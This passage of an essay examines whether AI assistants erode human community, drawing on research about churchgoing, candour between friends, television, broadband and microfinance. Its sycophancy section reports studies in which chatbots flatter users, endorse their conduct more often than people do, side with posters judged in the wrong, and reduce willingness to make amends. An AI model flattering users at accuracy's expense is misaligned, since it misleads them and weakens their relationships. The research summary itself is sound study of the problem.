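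The results for drugs are less believable. Repeal appears to have raised cocaine use among attenders by 3.6 points relative to non-attenders, but the total difference between the two groups was 1.4 points. The evidence on attendance is much stronger than the evidence on what happened to people who attended less.

### Deaths after repeal

In *Deaths of Despair and the Decline of American Religion*, Giles, Hungerman and Oostrom (2023) used the repeals to study deaths from suicide, drug poisoning and liver cirrhosis. Among people aged 45 to 64, repeal raised the yearly rate of such deaths by about 2 per 100,000, from an average of 51. The rise was clearest for suicide. Ten of the twelve other common causes of death they examined in this age group showed no significant change, which counts against the idea that repeal worsened health in general.

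The link to churchgoing is less certain. In the survey data, repeal was associated with a 9-percentage-point drop in weekly attendance in this age group, but the sample was small enough that chance could explain the drop. Death certificates also do not record who went to church, so the extra deaths might have been among people who stopped attending, or among people who had never attended but lost a visitor or a place to ask for help.

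Giles and colleagues also applied their estimate to the whole country. Deaths of this kind among middle-aged white Americans fell during the 1980s, then began to rise in the early 1990s. The rise began a few years after their churchgoing started to fall and before the painkiller OxyContin went on sale in 1996. By 1995 the rate was about 5 per 100,000 above its earlier trend. If a ten-point fall in weekly attendance causes 2 extra deaths per 100,000, the decline in churchgoing would explain about 40% of that early rise. This assumes that people who left church for other reasons were affected in the same way as those who left to go shopping. Giles and colleagues report that many left because they disliked the religious right. These people may have lost less by leaving, or more because they left altogether.

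Daily prayer held steady while attendance fell, so Giles and colleagues suspect that people lost the benefits of taking part. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Did the Decline in Religiosity Cause Deaths of Despair?*, Charles Fain Lehman replies that the study may have measured the benefit of social ties in general, and that work or a bowling league might protect people equally well. He also points out that the effect is small compared with the later rise in opioid deaths. Lim and Putnam's results give some reason to doubt that a bowling league would work as well, but they concern life satisfaction, and nobody has run the same test on deaths.

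The repeal of Sunday closing laws is relevant to AI because it shows that a competitor can weaken a congregation without being a good substitute for it. Malls have no sermon, no choir and no one to sit with the sick, but they drew people away from church just by being open at the same time. Television and broadband competed for many more hours, throughout the week.

An AI assistant competes less directly for the hour of the service because people can use it at any time. It is more likely to weaken their reasons for going, for example by answering a question about medicines or providing company on a bad evening. Repeal also suggests that the first sign would be people coming less often. A member who comes once a month still has her friends, but she will probably miss the Sunday when someone asks for volunteers.

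None of this proves that repeal was a mistake. People who went shopping presumably wanted to, and the old laws were hard on Jewish shopkeepers, who also closed on Saturdays. Gruber and Hungerman leave open whether churchgoing benefits other people enough to justify restricting trade.

### Robots, gods and preachers

In 2023 the psychologist Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues reported that religion had declined more where people had greater exposure to robots and AI. They found this pattern across countries, metropolitan areas and individuals, in data on more than three million people, and it remained after they controlled for wealth and other technologies. They suggest that people turn to religion partly for help with problems they cannot solve themselves, and need it less as machines solve more of those problems.

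This idea is interesting, but we can learn little about chatbots from it. Most of the data come from before ChatGPT, when exposure to automation often meant working in an industry that was buying robots. Those industries may also have been laying people off or drawing newcomers to the area, and either could affect religion. The data are also mainly people's own reports of how religious they were, and belief and attendance can change independently, as the figures on daily prayer show.

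In another paper that year, Jackson and colleagues tested machines as clergy. Kodai-ji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, has a robot preacher called Mindar. Visitors who heard Mindar found their preacher less credible than visitors who heard a human priest did, and they reported less religious commitment afterwards. These visitors had not been assigned at random, but the researchers got a similar result at a Taoist temple in Singapore, where they randomly assigned people to a human or robot preacher. In an online experiment, American Christians found a sermon less credible if the researchers said an AI program had written it. They doubted it partly because they thought a program could not think or feel as a person does.

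Jackson and colleagues argue that people believe religious leaders who show that they mean what they say, for instance by giving something up. On this account, a preacher's sacrifices show commitment, roughly as members' sacrifices do in Iannaccone's model. A robot that recommends fasting can't show commitment by fasting itself, because it doesn't get hungry. However, the experiments measured reactions to a single sermon, and people might get used to robot preachers.

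### Prayer apps and church policies

Most religious use of AI happens on phones. Bible Chat, an app that answers questions about scripture, had more than 30 million downloads by autumn 2025, though some users may have tried it only once. In a 2025 survey by the Christian polling firm Barna, about three in ten American adults agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as advice from a pastor. Yet in a Pew survey the same year, 73% said that AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. Both questions measure attitudes, not how many people pray with a chatbot or what they did before they started.

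Religious bodies have mostly tried to separate acceptable uses of AI from unacceptable ones. The Vatican's January 2025 document *Antiqua et nova* holds that AI can only simulate human relationships, but accepts that it could help people form real ones. In his 2026 message for World Communications Day, Pope Leo XIV warned that overly affectionate chatbots could shape people's emotions without their noticing. He separately urged priests in Rome not to have AI write their homilies. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution in 2023 calling on Christians to help shape the technology instead of only reacting to it.

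The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints uses AI in its own work. In 2024 it published principles stating that AI should support people's connection with God and not replace it. That principle is difficult to apply, because an assistant that helps a member prepare a Sunday school lesson may also replace the older teacher she would otherwise have phoned.

In *Chatbot Companionship Will Make Our Loneliness Crisis Worse*, the Christian writer Moore (2025) compares AI companions to the idols in the book of Isaiah, which a craftsman prays to after carving them from the same wood he burns for warmth. Moore objects that a companion only echoes its user, whereas a church brings together people who differ in politics and wealth. Most American churches are less mixed than this, given how often Chetty and colleagues found rich and poor people worshipping separately. But even in a very uniform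 congregation, the members did not choose one another.

The Catholic scholar Baggot (2025), in *The Quest for Connection in AI Companions*, is more willing to use AI companions. Baggot accepts that they might help trauma victims, or people struggling in a new social setting, practise social skills, ideally with friends or mentors to check the advice they get. But Baggot recognises that people who already have such friends are the most likely to benefit, while those without them are most at risk of relying on the machine. A congregation could provide these friends, but only to people who still attend.

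No study has yet established whether using AI changes how often people attend services. To find out, researchers would need to track the same people before and after they started using an AI assistant or companion, or randomly give some people access.

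## Do friends and family tell people hard truths, and does AI?

In the congregation, an older man told the mother that she lost her temper with her son too often. Critics of AI advice often assume that friends and relatives tell each other such hard truths all the time and that chatbots never do.

The worry rests on a more specific claim, that people accept an unwelcome truth more readily from someone who knows them, will see them again and has something to lose. The older man's remark carried weight for these reasons, but having something to lose also gave him a reason to say nothing. So the claim needs evidence both that people with a stake in a relationship speak up and that others listen when they do.

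### Leaving or speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when a firm, club or government starts to serve them badly. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to put things right, which he called voice. Easy exit tends to weaken voice because the people who care most about quality, and would have complained the loudest, often leave first. Hirschman's starting point was the Nigerian railway, which stayed inefficient despite competition from lorries, partly because the customers who switched were the ones most likely to have made trouble for its managers.

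Something similar can happen between friends. Suppose a woman's friend drinks too much at supper and then insults people, and the evenings he spoils over the next year will do her 100 units of harm. Telling him causes her 20 units of awkwardness and works half the time, so on average it leaves her 50 − 20 = 30 units better off than saying nothing. Dropping him would spare her all 100 units, but she would lose everything else the friendship gives her.

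| Value to her of the rest of the friendship | Cost to her if he punishes her for speaking | Speaking nets | Leaving nets | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 30 | 60 | Leaves |
| 90 | 0 | 30 | 10 | Speaks up |
| 90 | 60 | −30 | 10 | Leaves |
| 150 | 60 | −30 | −50 | Says nothing |

If the friendship matters little to her, she drifts away and he never learns why. If it matters more, she speaks up, because losing him would be worse. But she keeps quiet if he can punish her, perhaps by turning their other friends against her, and she would also lose too much by leaving.

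Hirschman argued that a complaint is more effective when the person making it could leave, and that organisations that can make leaving very hard often suppress complaints as well. The apparent fall in domestic violence after American states made divorce easier fits this view. People are probably most candid with each other when both would lose something by parting and neither can do the other much harm.

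AI companions could change these sums even if no AI system ever flattered anyone. In the case where the friendship is worth 90 and the friend cannot punish her, she would net 50 by leaving if an AI companion could replace 40 of that 90. That is more than the 30 she expects from speaking, so she would drift away. The friend would then miss a warning that his own chatbot could not give, because it has never had supper with him. This prediction comes only from the arithmetic and needs testing.

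### How often do friends speak up?

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser reported that people pass on good news more readily than bad. They called this the MUM effect, for keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* explains that they designed their experiment to exclude obvious reasons for silence, such as a past quarrel or a likely punishment. People also show this reluctance with strangers. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. In every city except Madrid, finders returned more of the cards with important good news than of those with important bad news.

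Friendship does not seem to make people less hesitant to share bad news. In *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008), 165 people reported a made-up test score to a close friend or a stranger. Those reporting a low score waited longer before speaking, and whether the listener was a friend made no significant difference, although people sometimes teased a friend as they broke the news.

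People sometimes keep bad news from friends because they care about them. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, Dibble (2017) asked students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam mark and that the friend then asked them about it. Their reluctance to share the mark averaged 5.4 out of 7 if the friend had failed and 2.3 if the friend had passed. Fear of upsetting the friend predicted this reluctance far better than fear of being blamed.

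A person may never learn that he interrupts people unless somebody tells him. Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *"Just Letting You Know..."*, studied this kind of useful criticism. They had a researcher put chocolate, lipstick or red marker on her face and survey people on a university campus. Of the 155 people who said afterwards that they had noticed the mark, four had told her.

Strangers may feel that a smudge is none of their business, so the team also recruited 50 pairs of friends, roommates or romantic partners. One person in each pair had to think of a criticism that would help the other, such as reckless driving or too much time on the phone. Before the conversation, 86% of those about to hear the criticism said they would choose to hear it, but only 48% of those about to give it would have chosen to. The critics guessed that their partners' wish to hear it was 5.2 out of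 10, but it was 7.0. Even after the conversation, they underestimated how much their partners had valued it.

In another of the team's experiments, 721 people imagined problems at work. They misjudged how much a colleague would want to know by about the same amount for close friends as for strangers. They underestimated this by 2.2 points for serious problems, such as repeated errors, and by 0.8 points for minor ones, such as a sweat stain.

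One of the four authors, Francesca Gino, has faced accusations of manipulating data in other papers. The other three audited this paper and reported on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report on their work with her, that she had not collected or analysed any of the data. They also said they had found no problem that would change how to read the results.

People may also keep quiet because they expect honesty to go worse than it does. Levine and Cohen (2018), in *You can handle the truth*, asked some participants to be completely honest with everyone in their lives for three days. Being honest was more pleasant and did less harm to their relationships than people had predicted. According to Chicago Booth's *People can handle the truth (more than you think)*, the same was true when participants gave negative feedback to someone close to them. But the researchers' instructions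 gave participants an excuse to be honest that people don't usually have, and participants could still avoid the subjects they most feared.

Withholding a hard truth is sometimes kinder. According to Chicago Booth's *Why we should teach people how lie*, people tend to find a white lie acceptable when a colleague asks about his ugly suit just before a presentation and has nothing else to wear, but most think he should hear the truth if he asks the day before. Le and Chopik (2025), in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, warn that needlessly hurtful honesty can damage a relationship. They also cite research in which friends hardly agreed about who was honest, so someone who wants a frank friend may have trouble identifying one.

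On this evidence, the older man in the congregation was unusual. People who know someone well have more hard truths to tell them, but also more reasons to stay quiet.

### Telling people what they already know

Spouses and relatives also influence people by repeating their complaints, even when they say nothing new. A man who smokes already knows the risks, but his wife keeps complaining about it.

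In 1987 the sociologist Debra Umberson argued that marriage and parenthood discourage unhealthy habits partly because family members monitor one another. In 1992 she reported on American adults interviewed twice, three years apart. Marriage brought much more monitoring to men than to women, and women did more of the monitoring. People whose marriages ended between the interviews took up more unhealthy behaviour, while those who got married changed little. Losing a spouse's supervision could explain the increase, but so could grief or money trouble.

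Megan Lewis and Karen Rook reported in 1999 that people behaved more healthily but were also more distressed when a particular friend or relative pressed them about their health. None of these researchers could randomly assign which people had a nagging spouse, so the effect on health remains uncertain. If it is real, it comes from pressure that people did not ask for and cannot easily stop.

### What happens when people ask a chatbot?

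Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured it in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. On average, the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided the poster was in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

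The human answers in this comparison came from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, not from the users' friends, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). These advisers will almost never meet the person who asked, and they lose nothing by being blunt. The comparison therefore shows that the models flattered people more than outspoken strangers do, but not whether they flattered people more than friends do. Research on bad news suggests that many of the posters' friends would have kept their opinions to themselves.

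Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test whether flattery affects how people handle a quarrel. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. Those who read the approving reply were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, scoring 28% lower in one experiment and 21% lower in the other. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had read approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read disapproval.

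In the remaining experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering version were 10% less willing to make amends, or about half a point lower on a seven-point scale. This effect was milder but is probably a better guide to ordinary use. The researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

None of these participants talked to a neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may be due to the critical replies persuading people to apologise. A later paper, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation. It compared flattering and neutral chatbots in a test with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, those with the flattering chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that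 person's point of view less, than those with the neutral one. If critical replies do explain part of Cheng's result, people are willing to hear hard truths from a chatbot.

In one of Cheng's experiments, the researchers told some participants that a reply came from another person and the rest that it came from an AI system. People trusted the supposed human more, but the reply's effect on their willingness to make amends did not differ significantly between the two groups. Since the supposed human was an anonymous stranger, the experiment cannot show that a chatbot's criticism would influence someone as much as a sister's. It does suggest that an adviser can influence people who don't trust it much.

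### Three weeks of agreement

A flattering conversation with an AI would matter less if the user's friends corrected her afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people to examine whether people would still turn to those friends, and published their analysis plans in advance.

In the first study, 228 participants reported what they want from a conversation about a personal problem. They valued understanding and reassurance more from someone close to them than from an AI system, but valued practical advice and new perspectives about equally from either. People apparently do not go to their friends mainly for correction. In the next study, 391 people discussed a problem with either a flattering or a neutral chatbot. They rated the flattering one higher for understanding and reassurance, but not for information. The flattering chatbot therefore gave the kind of support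 that people look for from friends.

In the next study, 592 people named a friend, partner or relative they would normally consult, then discussed their problem with a chatbot. Those who got the flattering version expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and felt more strongly that they had already discussed the problem enough. Both effects were small, at about a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). The second effect is more worrying for candour, because people who feel they have talked enough may not tell a friend their plan, which leaves the friend no chance to object.

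The longest study followed 1,364 participants for three weeks. Those given a chatbot were assigned 12 conversations with it about situations in which they might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, users of the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to the people close to them. Their preference for people was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than that of users of a neutral chatbot.

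Users of the flattering chatbot were also a little less satisfied with their interactions with other people, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute much of this difference to users comparing people with the chatbot. Users of the neutral chatbot felt better understood by people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but among users of the flattering one the gap was only 0.13. The flattering chatbot did not significantly change how well people felt others understood them, or how willing they were to admit they might be wrong.

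Satisfaction fell by only a fifth of a point, on a measure the researchers had classed as exploratory. They also paid people to talk on a schedule about topics chosen to make flattery risky. However, the study lasted three weeks, which is a short time in a friendship, and its chatbots forgot each conversation when it ended. An assistant that remembered past conversations might draw people in further.

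### Is the flattery built in?

Ibrahim and colleagues used the same 2024 version of GPT-4o for every chatbot in these studies. They made it flattering, neutral or challenging mostly by changing its instructions, so a language model does not have to flatter people. But GPT-4o leaned towards flattery, and to get neutral answers the team had to add a second step that removed leftover praise and agreement.

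AI models' tendency to agree with users probably comes from training. Developers train their models partly on which answers people prefer, and in 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of that preference. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users so heavily. The company said that it had started training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy.

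Companies then made progress on their own tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%. That December, Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1, released the same summer as GPT-5. But when Anthropic had the 4.5 models take over real conversations that had already gone wrong, they changed course appropriately in only 10% to 37% of cases, depending on the model.

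Both companies have since replaced these models, so the figures are better evidence of how quickly training can reduce sycophancy than of how much remains. Sycophancy may be hardest to remove from personal advice. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, in which sycophancy was most common in advice about relationships. Some users also pushed Claude towards agreeing with them.

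Many people like being agreed with. In the last of Ibrahim's studies, 500 people talked briefly to the flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say they chose it because it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other chatbots to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Cheng and colleagues also found that people rated flattering answers more highly and were 13% more inclined to come back. A company that competes for users' time therefore has a reason to tolerate flattery, although the 45% who chose one of the other two chatbots are a large market for something franker.

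Most people chose flattery, yet 86% of the people in Abi-Esber's pairs wanted to hear criticism. Perhaps people want to know about a particular fault but do not want to spend time regularly with a critic. If so, AI companions are likely to be less frank than assistants, because their makers are selling companionship. Training a model to be warmer may also make it less frank, even if nobody intends that. Ibrahim, Hafner and Luc Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that such training can make language models less accurate and more sycophantic.

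### When the chatbot was franker

Chatbots sometimes volunteer hard truths. Littlejohn (2026), in *Claude Is Not Your Friend*, describes asking Claude for help with time management. Claude suggested some phone settings and then told him he was "trying to solve an anxiety problem with productivity hacks". He had not asked for a diagnosis, but he recognised this one as correct and largely overcame the anxiety within a month.

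He still wrote the essay as a warning. He already knew himself well from good therapy with people, and when Claude flattered him by urging more self-care, he pushed back. He also showed the conversation to a couple of friends to check it. Even so, he felt increasingly drawn to confide in Claude at the end of each working day. Someone without those friends might have received the same good diagnosis and then a lot of bad advice.

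In a larger test in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory argue about it with GPT-4 Turbo, which had been instructed to change their minds. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A relative might lose patience or fear a scene at Christmas, but neither problem affected the model. Having nothing at stake can make it easier to be frank, as it does for the strangers on Reddit.

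Developers can make AI more candid if they are willing to please some users less, because its flattery comes mainly from training and from users' preferences. But someone still has to tell the system about the problem, as Littlejohn did when he described his working day to Claude in detail. Assistants with access to people's messages will learn more without being told, but their users will have less privacy.

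It will be harder to give an AI system the influence that a spouse or a neighbour has over a person. A man can set up an assistant to ask him every evening how much he has had to drink, and it may ask more patiently than his wife does. But he can lie to it or turn it off, and he won't have to face it the next morning.

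## What happened when earlier technologies replaced other people?

People worried that technology would replace human company long before chatbots existed. In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam described a decline in American civic life that began in the 1960s and sped up in the 1990s. Americans joined fewer clubs, went to fewer meetings and had friends round less often. The title refers to a rise in the number of people bowling while league membership fell sharply. Putnam attributed about half of the decline to the gradual dying out of an unusually civic generation, and perhaps a quarter to television.

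A trend like this cannot show what caused it. During the same decades more women took paid jobs and families moved to the suburbs, and anything else that increased steadily would match the decline about equally well. Comparing heavy viewers with light ones does not help much, because people with no meeting to go to may watch television instead. *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (Olken, 2009) gives the example of a village whose head is too incompetent to organise any groups. Olken also points out that Putnam's causal evidence came from a single study of three isolated Canadian communities in the 1970s.

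Better evidence comes from natural experiments, in which one group of people happens to get a technology and a similar group doesn't. The spread of Craigslist and the repeal of Sunday closing laws came close, but neither offered a substitute for other people's company or help.

### Television behind the mountains

On the Indonesian island of Java, mountains block television signals to some villages but not to others nearby. Olken surveyed about 600 villages in 2003 and 2004 and compared places in the same district that received different numbers of channels. In 1990, before private television arrived, the villages that would later have good reception looked much like the rest. Each extra channel led people to spend about 14 more minutes a day on television and radio, on top of roughly three hours. Half of the increase was radio, probably because the same mountains block both signals, so the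 study measures the combined effect of the two.

The average village had 179 groups, from Koran study circles to school committees. Each extra channel reduced the number by about 7%. Groups that did things for the village declined most, such as neighbourhood associations and volunteer teams that repaired paths and drains. The number of groups with a savings club, in which members pay in at each meeting and take turns collecting the pot, fell by about 14%. Religious groups showed no clear change. The share of people who said others in general can be trusted fell by 3.6 percentage points, from an average of 25%, though trust in neighbours hardly changed.

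Villagers attended fewer meetings, and they also seem to have visited each other's homes less, although the drop in visits does not appear in every version of the analysis.

An extra fourteen minutes of viewing and listening a day adds up to 21 hours over three months, during which the average adult went to about one fewer meeting. Most of the extra viewing and listening must therefore have replaced something else or gone on in the background. The study does not put a value on the viewing and listening or on the meetings, and someone who enjoyed the 21 hours might think them a fair exchange for one meeting of the neighbourhood association.

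The villages' public business did not obviously suffer either. All the villages were building a road with public money, and each held open meetings to plan the work and account for the spending. Attendance fell by about 3% for each extra channel, but as many people spoke up as before. Engineers who dug samples out of the finished roads found no more money missing in villages with better reception. Putnam had argued in earlier work on Italy that places with a weaker civic life end up with worse government. In Java, at least on these road projects, the people who still came to the meetings seem to have been enough to prevent that.

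Olken checked the main result with national surveys from before and after private television spread across Indonesia in the 1990s. Each extra channel lowered the share of people who had taken part in any group by 2.4 percentage points. But this analysis relies on village heads' reports of which channels people could receive, and in the Java villages such reports predicted neither how much people watched nor how many groups there were. The national result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the main support comes from the Java survey, in which households reported which channels they could see clearly.

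*Watching alone* (Bruni and Stanca, 2008) examined whether people are unhappier as a result, using World Values Survey data from 80 countries between 1990 and 2004. Bruni and Stanca found that relational goods make people more satisfied with their lives and that television crowds these goods out. They suggest that this is one reason why rising incomes have done less for happiness than economists expected, since richer people spend less of their lives on relationships. Lonely people may also watch more television, and Bruni and Stanca used a statistical method designed to allow for this. The method needs something that affects viewing without affecting satisfaction in any other way, which is harder to find in a survey of attitudes than in the mountainous terrain Olken used. Their study gives a reason to think that people miss the company television displaces, but Olken's is much better evidence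 that television displaces it.

### Two accidents of the telephone network

The internet could either help or harm social life because, unlike television, it lets people reach each other. *Broadband Internet and social capital* (Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues, 2022) found that broadband harmed civic life in Britain, while *Surfing Alone?* (Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann) found no such harm in Germany. Both studies estimated broadband's effect by using decisions that telephone engineers had made before broadband was introduced.

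| | Britain | East Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Why some homes had worse connections | They were further from the telephone exchange, and copper wire loses speed with distance | They had fibre lines from the 1990s that turned out not to work with broadband |
| People studied | About 20,000, between 1991 and 2017 | About 3,000, between 2001 and 2009 |
| Main result | People 1.8 km closer to the exchange became 4.7% less likely to take part in an organisation | People in the areas with the wrong lines fell behind on an index of social life by 11% of a standard deviation |
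| Seeing friends | No clear effect, up to 2008 | No clear effect |

The British telephone network dates from the 1930s, when the length of the wire made no difference to a call. Before broadband spread in 2005, participation followed similar trends at all distances from the exchange. Afterwards it fell more among people who lived near the exchange. About 28% of people took part in an organisation, so the 4.7% drop amounts to 1.3 percentage points. Volunteer service groups lost about 10% of their participants and political parties lost 19%, though only 5% and 3% of people had taken part in them. Geraci and colleagues estimate that about 450,000 people were affected.

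In East Germany, the state telephone company gave 11% of households what it believed was the most modern network in the world. Those lines later prevented the households from getting broadband. They ended up with less social life than their neighbours, the opposite of what we would expect if broadband damaged social life.

The size of the German benefit is hard to believe. Living in one of the badly wired areas lowered the chance of having broadband by only 8 percentage points. That difference could explain the gap in the index only if getting broadband raised a person's score by about 1.3 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population into the top tenth. Bauernschuster and colleagues also followed individual Germans before and after they got broadband, and found a gain of about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Their study, which Deutsche Telekom partly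 funded, is decent evidence that broadband did no large harm, but poor evidence of a large benefit.

The British figures have a similar problem. Living 1.8 km closer to the exchange raised the share of people who said they had broadband by less than one percentage point, but it apparently lowered participation by 1.3 points. For both figures to be right, some people must have given up their groups without getting broadband. Geraci and colleagues reply that people often did not know what kind of connection they had, and that a faster line keeps existing users online for longer. That is plausible, but it means nobody knows how much a given amount of internet use reduces participation.

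Geraci and colleagues attribute the difference between Britain and Germany to how people used the internet. In 2005 Britons were more likely to use it for shopping and games, and Germans for keeping in touch and following public affairs. Germans had also been more active in groups to start with. But Bauernschuster and colleagues cite a study which found that the internet lowered voter turnout in West Germany, and this does not fit the idea that Germans were too engaged in public life to be affected.

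The two studies also measured different things. Only two items in the German index were clearly lower in the badly wired areas: going to the theatre and similar events, and interest in politics. Neither requires joining a group. Both studies could be right, because broadband may make it easier to book an evening out and also easier to skip a committee meeting.

By 2017, when most British adults were on social media, newer ways of taking part online had not restored what British groups had lost. Italy may have recovered more, as Geraci and colleagues describe research there in which broadband first reduced political engagement, but social media later drew people back through new kinds of political movements.

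### When a lender came to the village

Microfinance firms, unlike television or broadband, can do something neighbours do for each other, which is lend money. They make small loans to poor households that banks will not serve. In much of India, such households had relied on relatives and friends for loans. *Changes in Social Network Structure in Response to Exposure to Formal Credit* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to those relationships once people could borrow from a firm.

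A lender planned to enter 75 villages in the state of Karnataka but had reached only 43 when an industry crisis stopped it. Banerjee and colleagues surveyed all 75 villages in 2006, before the lender arrived, and again in 2012. Among other things, they asked people whom they visited, prayed with, borrowed rice from and went to for advice. In the villages the lender reached, the chance that any two households had a tie fell by 11% relative to the other villages. A difference that large would turn up about one time in thirteen even if lending had no effect.

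The lender had not chosen at random which villages to enter first, so the team repeated the test in the city of Hyderabad, where another lender had randomly chosen 52 of 104 neighbourhoods to enter two years before the rest. Lending stopped everywhere in 2010. Two years later, when neither group could get such a loan, people in the neighbourhoods that got credit first were still 22% less likely than people in the others to have a tie with any given neighbour.

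More surprisingly, households that were unlikely to borrow also lost ties. The team used household characteristics to predict who would borrow if they could, then compared similar households in places with and without a lender. In Karnataka, an existing tie between two households unlikely to borrow was 5.8 percentage points more likely to disappear if the lender came. In Hyderabad, there were 22% fewer ties of this kind where credit had arrived early. These two results are much less likely to be due to chance than the overall declines. Some of these households may have borrowed after all, but if that explained the losses, ties between likely borrowers should have suffered more, and they did not.

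Borrowers could now get money without relying on the goodwill of relatives. Households that were unlikely to borrow got less from friends and relatives than before, and in Hyderabad their spending began to rise and fall more with their income. Likely borrowers could cope with a bad month about as well as before.

Formal finance does not always have this effect. Banerjee and colleagues cite a study from Nepal in which people who received savings accounts kept more of their ties and made new ones, and another study in which members of the same borrowing group grew closer. A savings account may leave its owner with more money to lend, while weekly loan repayments leave a borrower with less. But both studies looked mainly at the people who used the service.

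### How a non-user loses a friend

Banerjee and colleagues explain the losses with a model of people who keep up friendships by going to places such as a town square or a tea shop. Suppose that Asha, Bina and Chitra go to the same tea shop most evenings, and that the time and effort of going count as minus 10 points for each of them. Bina gains 7 points from seeing Asha, who can usually lend her a little money, and 5 from seeing Chitra, so she is 2 points better off for going. Chitra is also 2 points better off, with 7 from seeing Asha and 5 from seeing Bina.

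Then Asha takes out a loan. She no longer needs to borrow from her neighbours, and her weekly repayments leave her less to lend them, so she stops going to the tea shop. An evening there is now worth 5 to Bina, but she still gives up 10 to go, so she stays at home, and so does Chitra. A year later Bina and Chitra have drifted apart, although neither borrowed from the firm and they like each other as much as before.

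Bina could also visit Chitra at home. If the burden of a visit were 3 for each of them, both would be 2 better off, as before. The model therefore applies to people who meet because they happen to be in the same place, which describes acquaintances better than close friends.

In the earlier example of the ten members and their visiting rota, everyone who left the group had an AI companion. Bina and Chitra have no substitute, and no shared duty has broken down. They stop seeing each other only because each had relied on a third person to make the evening worthwhile.

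The model also fits the finding that households in Karnataka lost ties based on advice, which the lender did not offer. This would happen if people borrowed money and asked for advice in the same place, and stopped going there. The team built the model to explain the Karnataka results before they looked at the Hyderabad data, which then showed much the same pattern. But their surveys recorded who had ties with whom but not who went out in the evening, so the tea shop explanation is still an inference.

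Olken found a hint of the same thing in Java, where 30% of households had no television. Visits to and from those households fell the most. Olken suggests that people with televisions increasingly preferred staying in to watch over visiting neighbours who had none. If so, those neighbours lost company even though they had no television themselves.

### Friends as matchmakers

Software has also largely taken over the job of introducing couples, which friends used to do. In 2019 the sociologists Michael Rosenfeld, Reuben Thomas and Sonia Hausen published an analysis of national surveys from 2009 and 2017 that asked Americans how they met their partners. Among heterosexual couples who met in 1995, about 33% met through friends. Among those who met in 2017, 20% met through friends and 39% met online. Meeting online became more common than meeting through friends around 2013. Over time, a smaller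 share of the couples who met online were introduced by a friend or relative.

This is a trend, so the objection to Putnam's applies here too, but the technology does exactly the job that friends stopped doing. Researchers don't need a natural experiment involving mountain ranges or telephone exchanges to connect a couple's first meeting with the website where it took place. It is harder to know how many of these people would otherwise have met a partner through friends and how many would have stayed single.

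People with few possible partners nearby gained the most from online dating. About two thirds of the same-sex couples who met in 2017 had met online. Thomas found that couples who met online were more likely to differ in race, religion and education, so dating sites bring together people from different backgrounds, which congregations rarely do. Dating sites also let people look for a partner without their friends knowing.

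Studies disagree about how well couples who met online do. In 2013 John Cacioppo and colleagues reported on about 19,000 Americans who had married since 2005. Of those who had met online, 6.0% had since separated or divorced, compared with 7.7% of the others. The dating company eHarmony paid for the study. In 2020 Gina Potarca found that Swiss couples who had met through dating apps were about as satisfied as other couples. But in 2024 Liesel Sharabi and Elizabeth Dorrance Hall reported that married Americans who had met online were less satisfied and felt less secure in their marriages than those who had met offline. In 2025 Marta Kowal and colleagues studied more than 6,600 people from 50 countries and found slightly lower satisfaction and less intense love among those who had met their partners online.

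All the gaps are small, and nobody randomly assigned people to meet online or at a friend's party. People who turn to an app may differ from those who do not, and the apps changed a great deal over these years. A friend who introduces two people knows them both and will hear about it if one behaves badly. The recent results fit the idea that couples who meet online are worse off without such a friend, but they do not test it.

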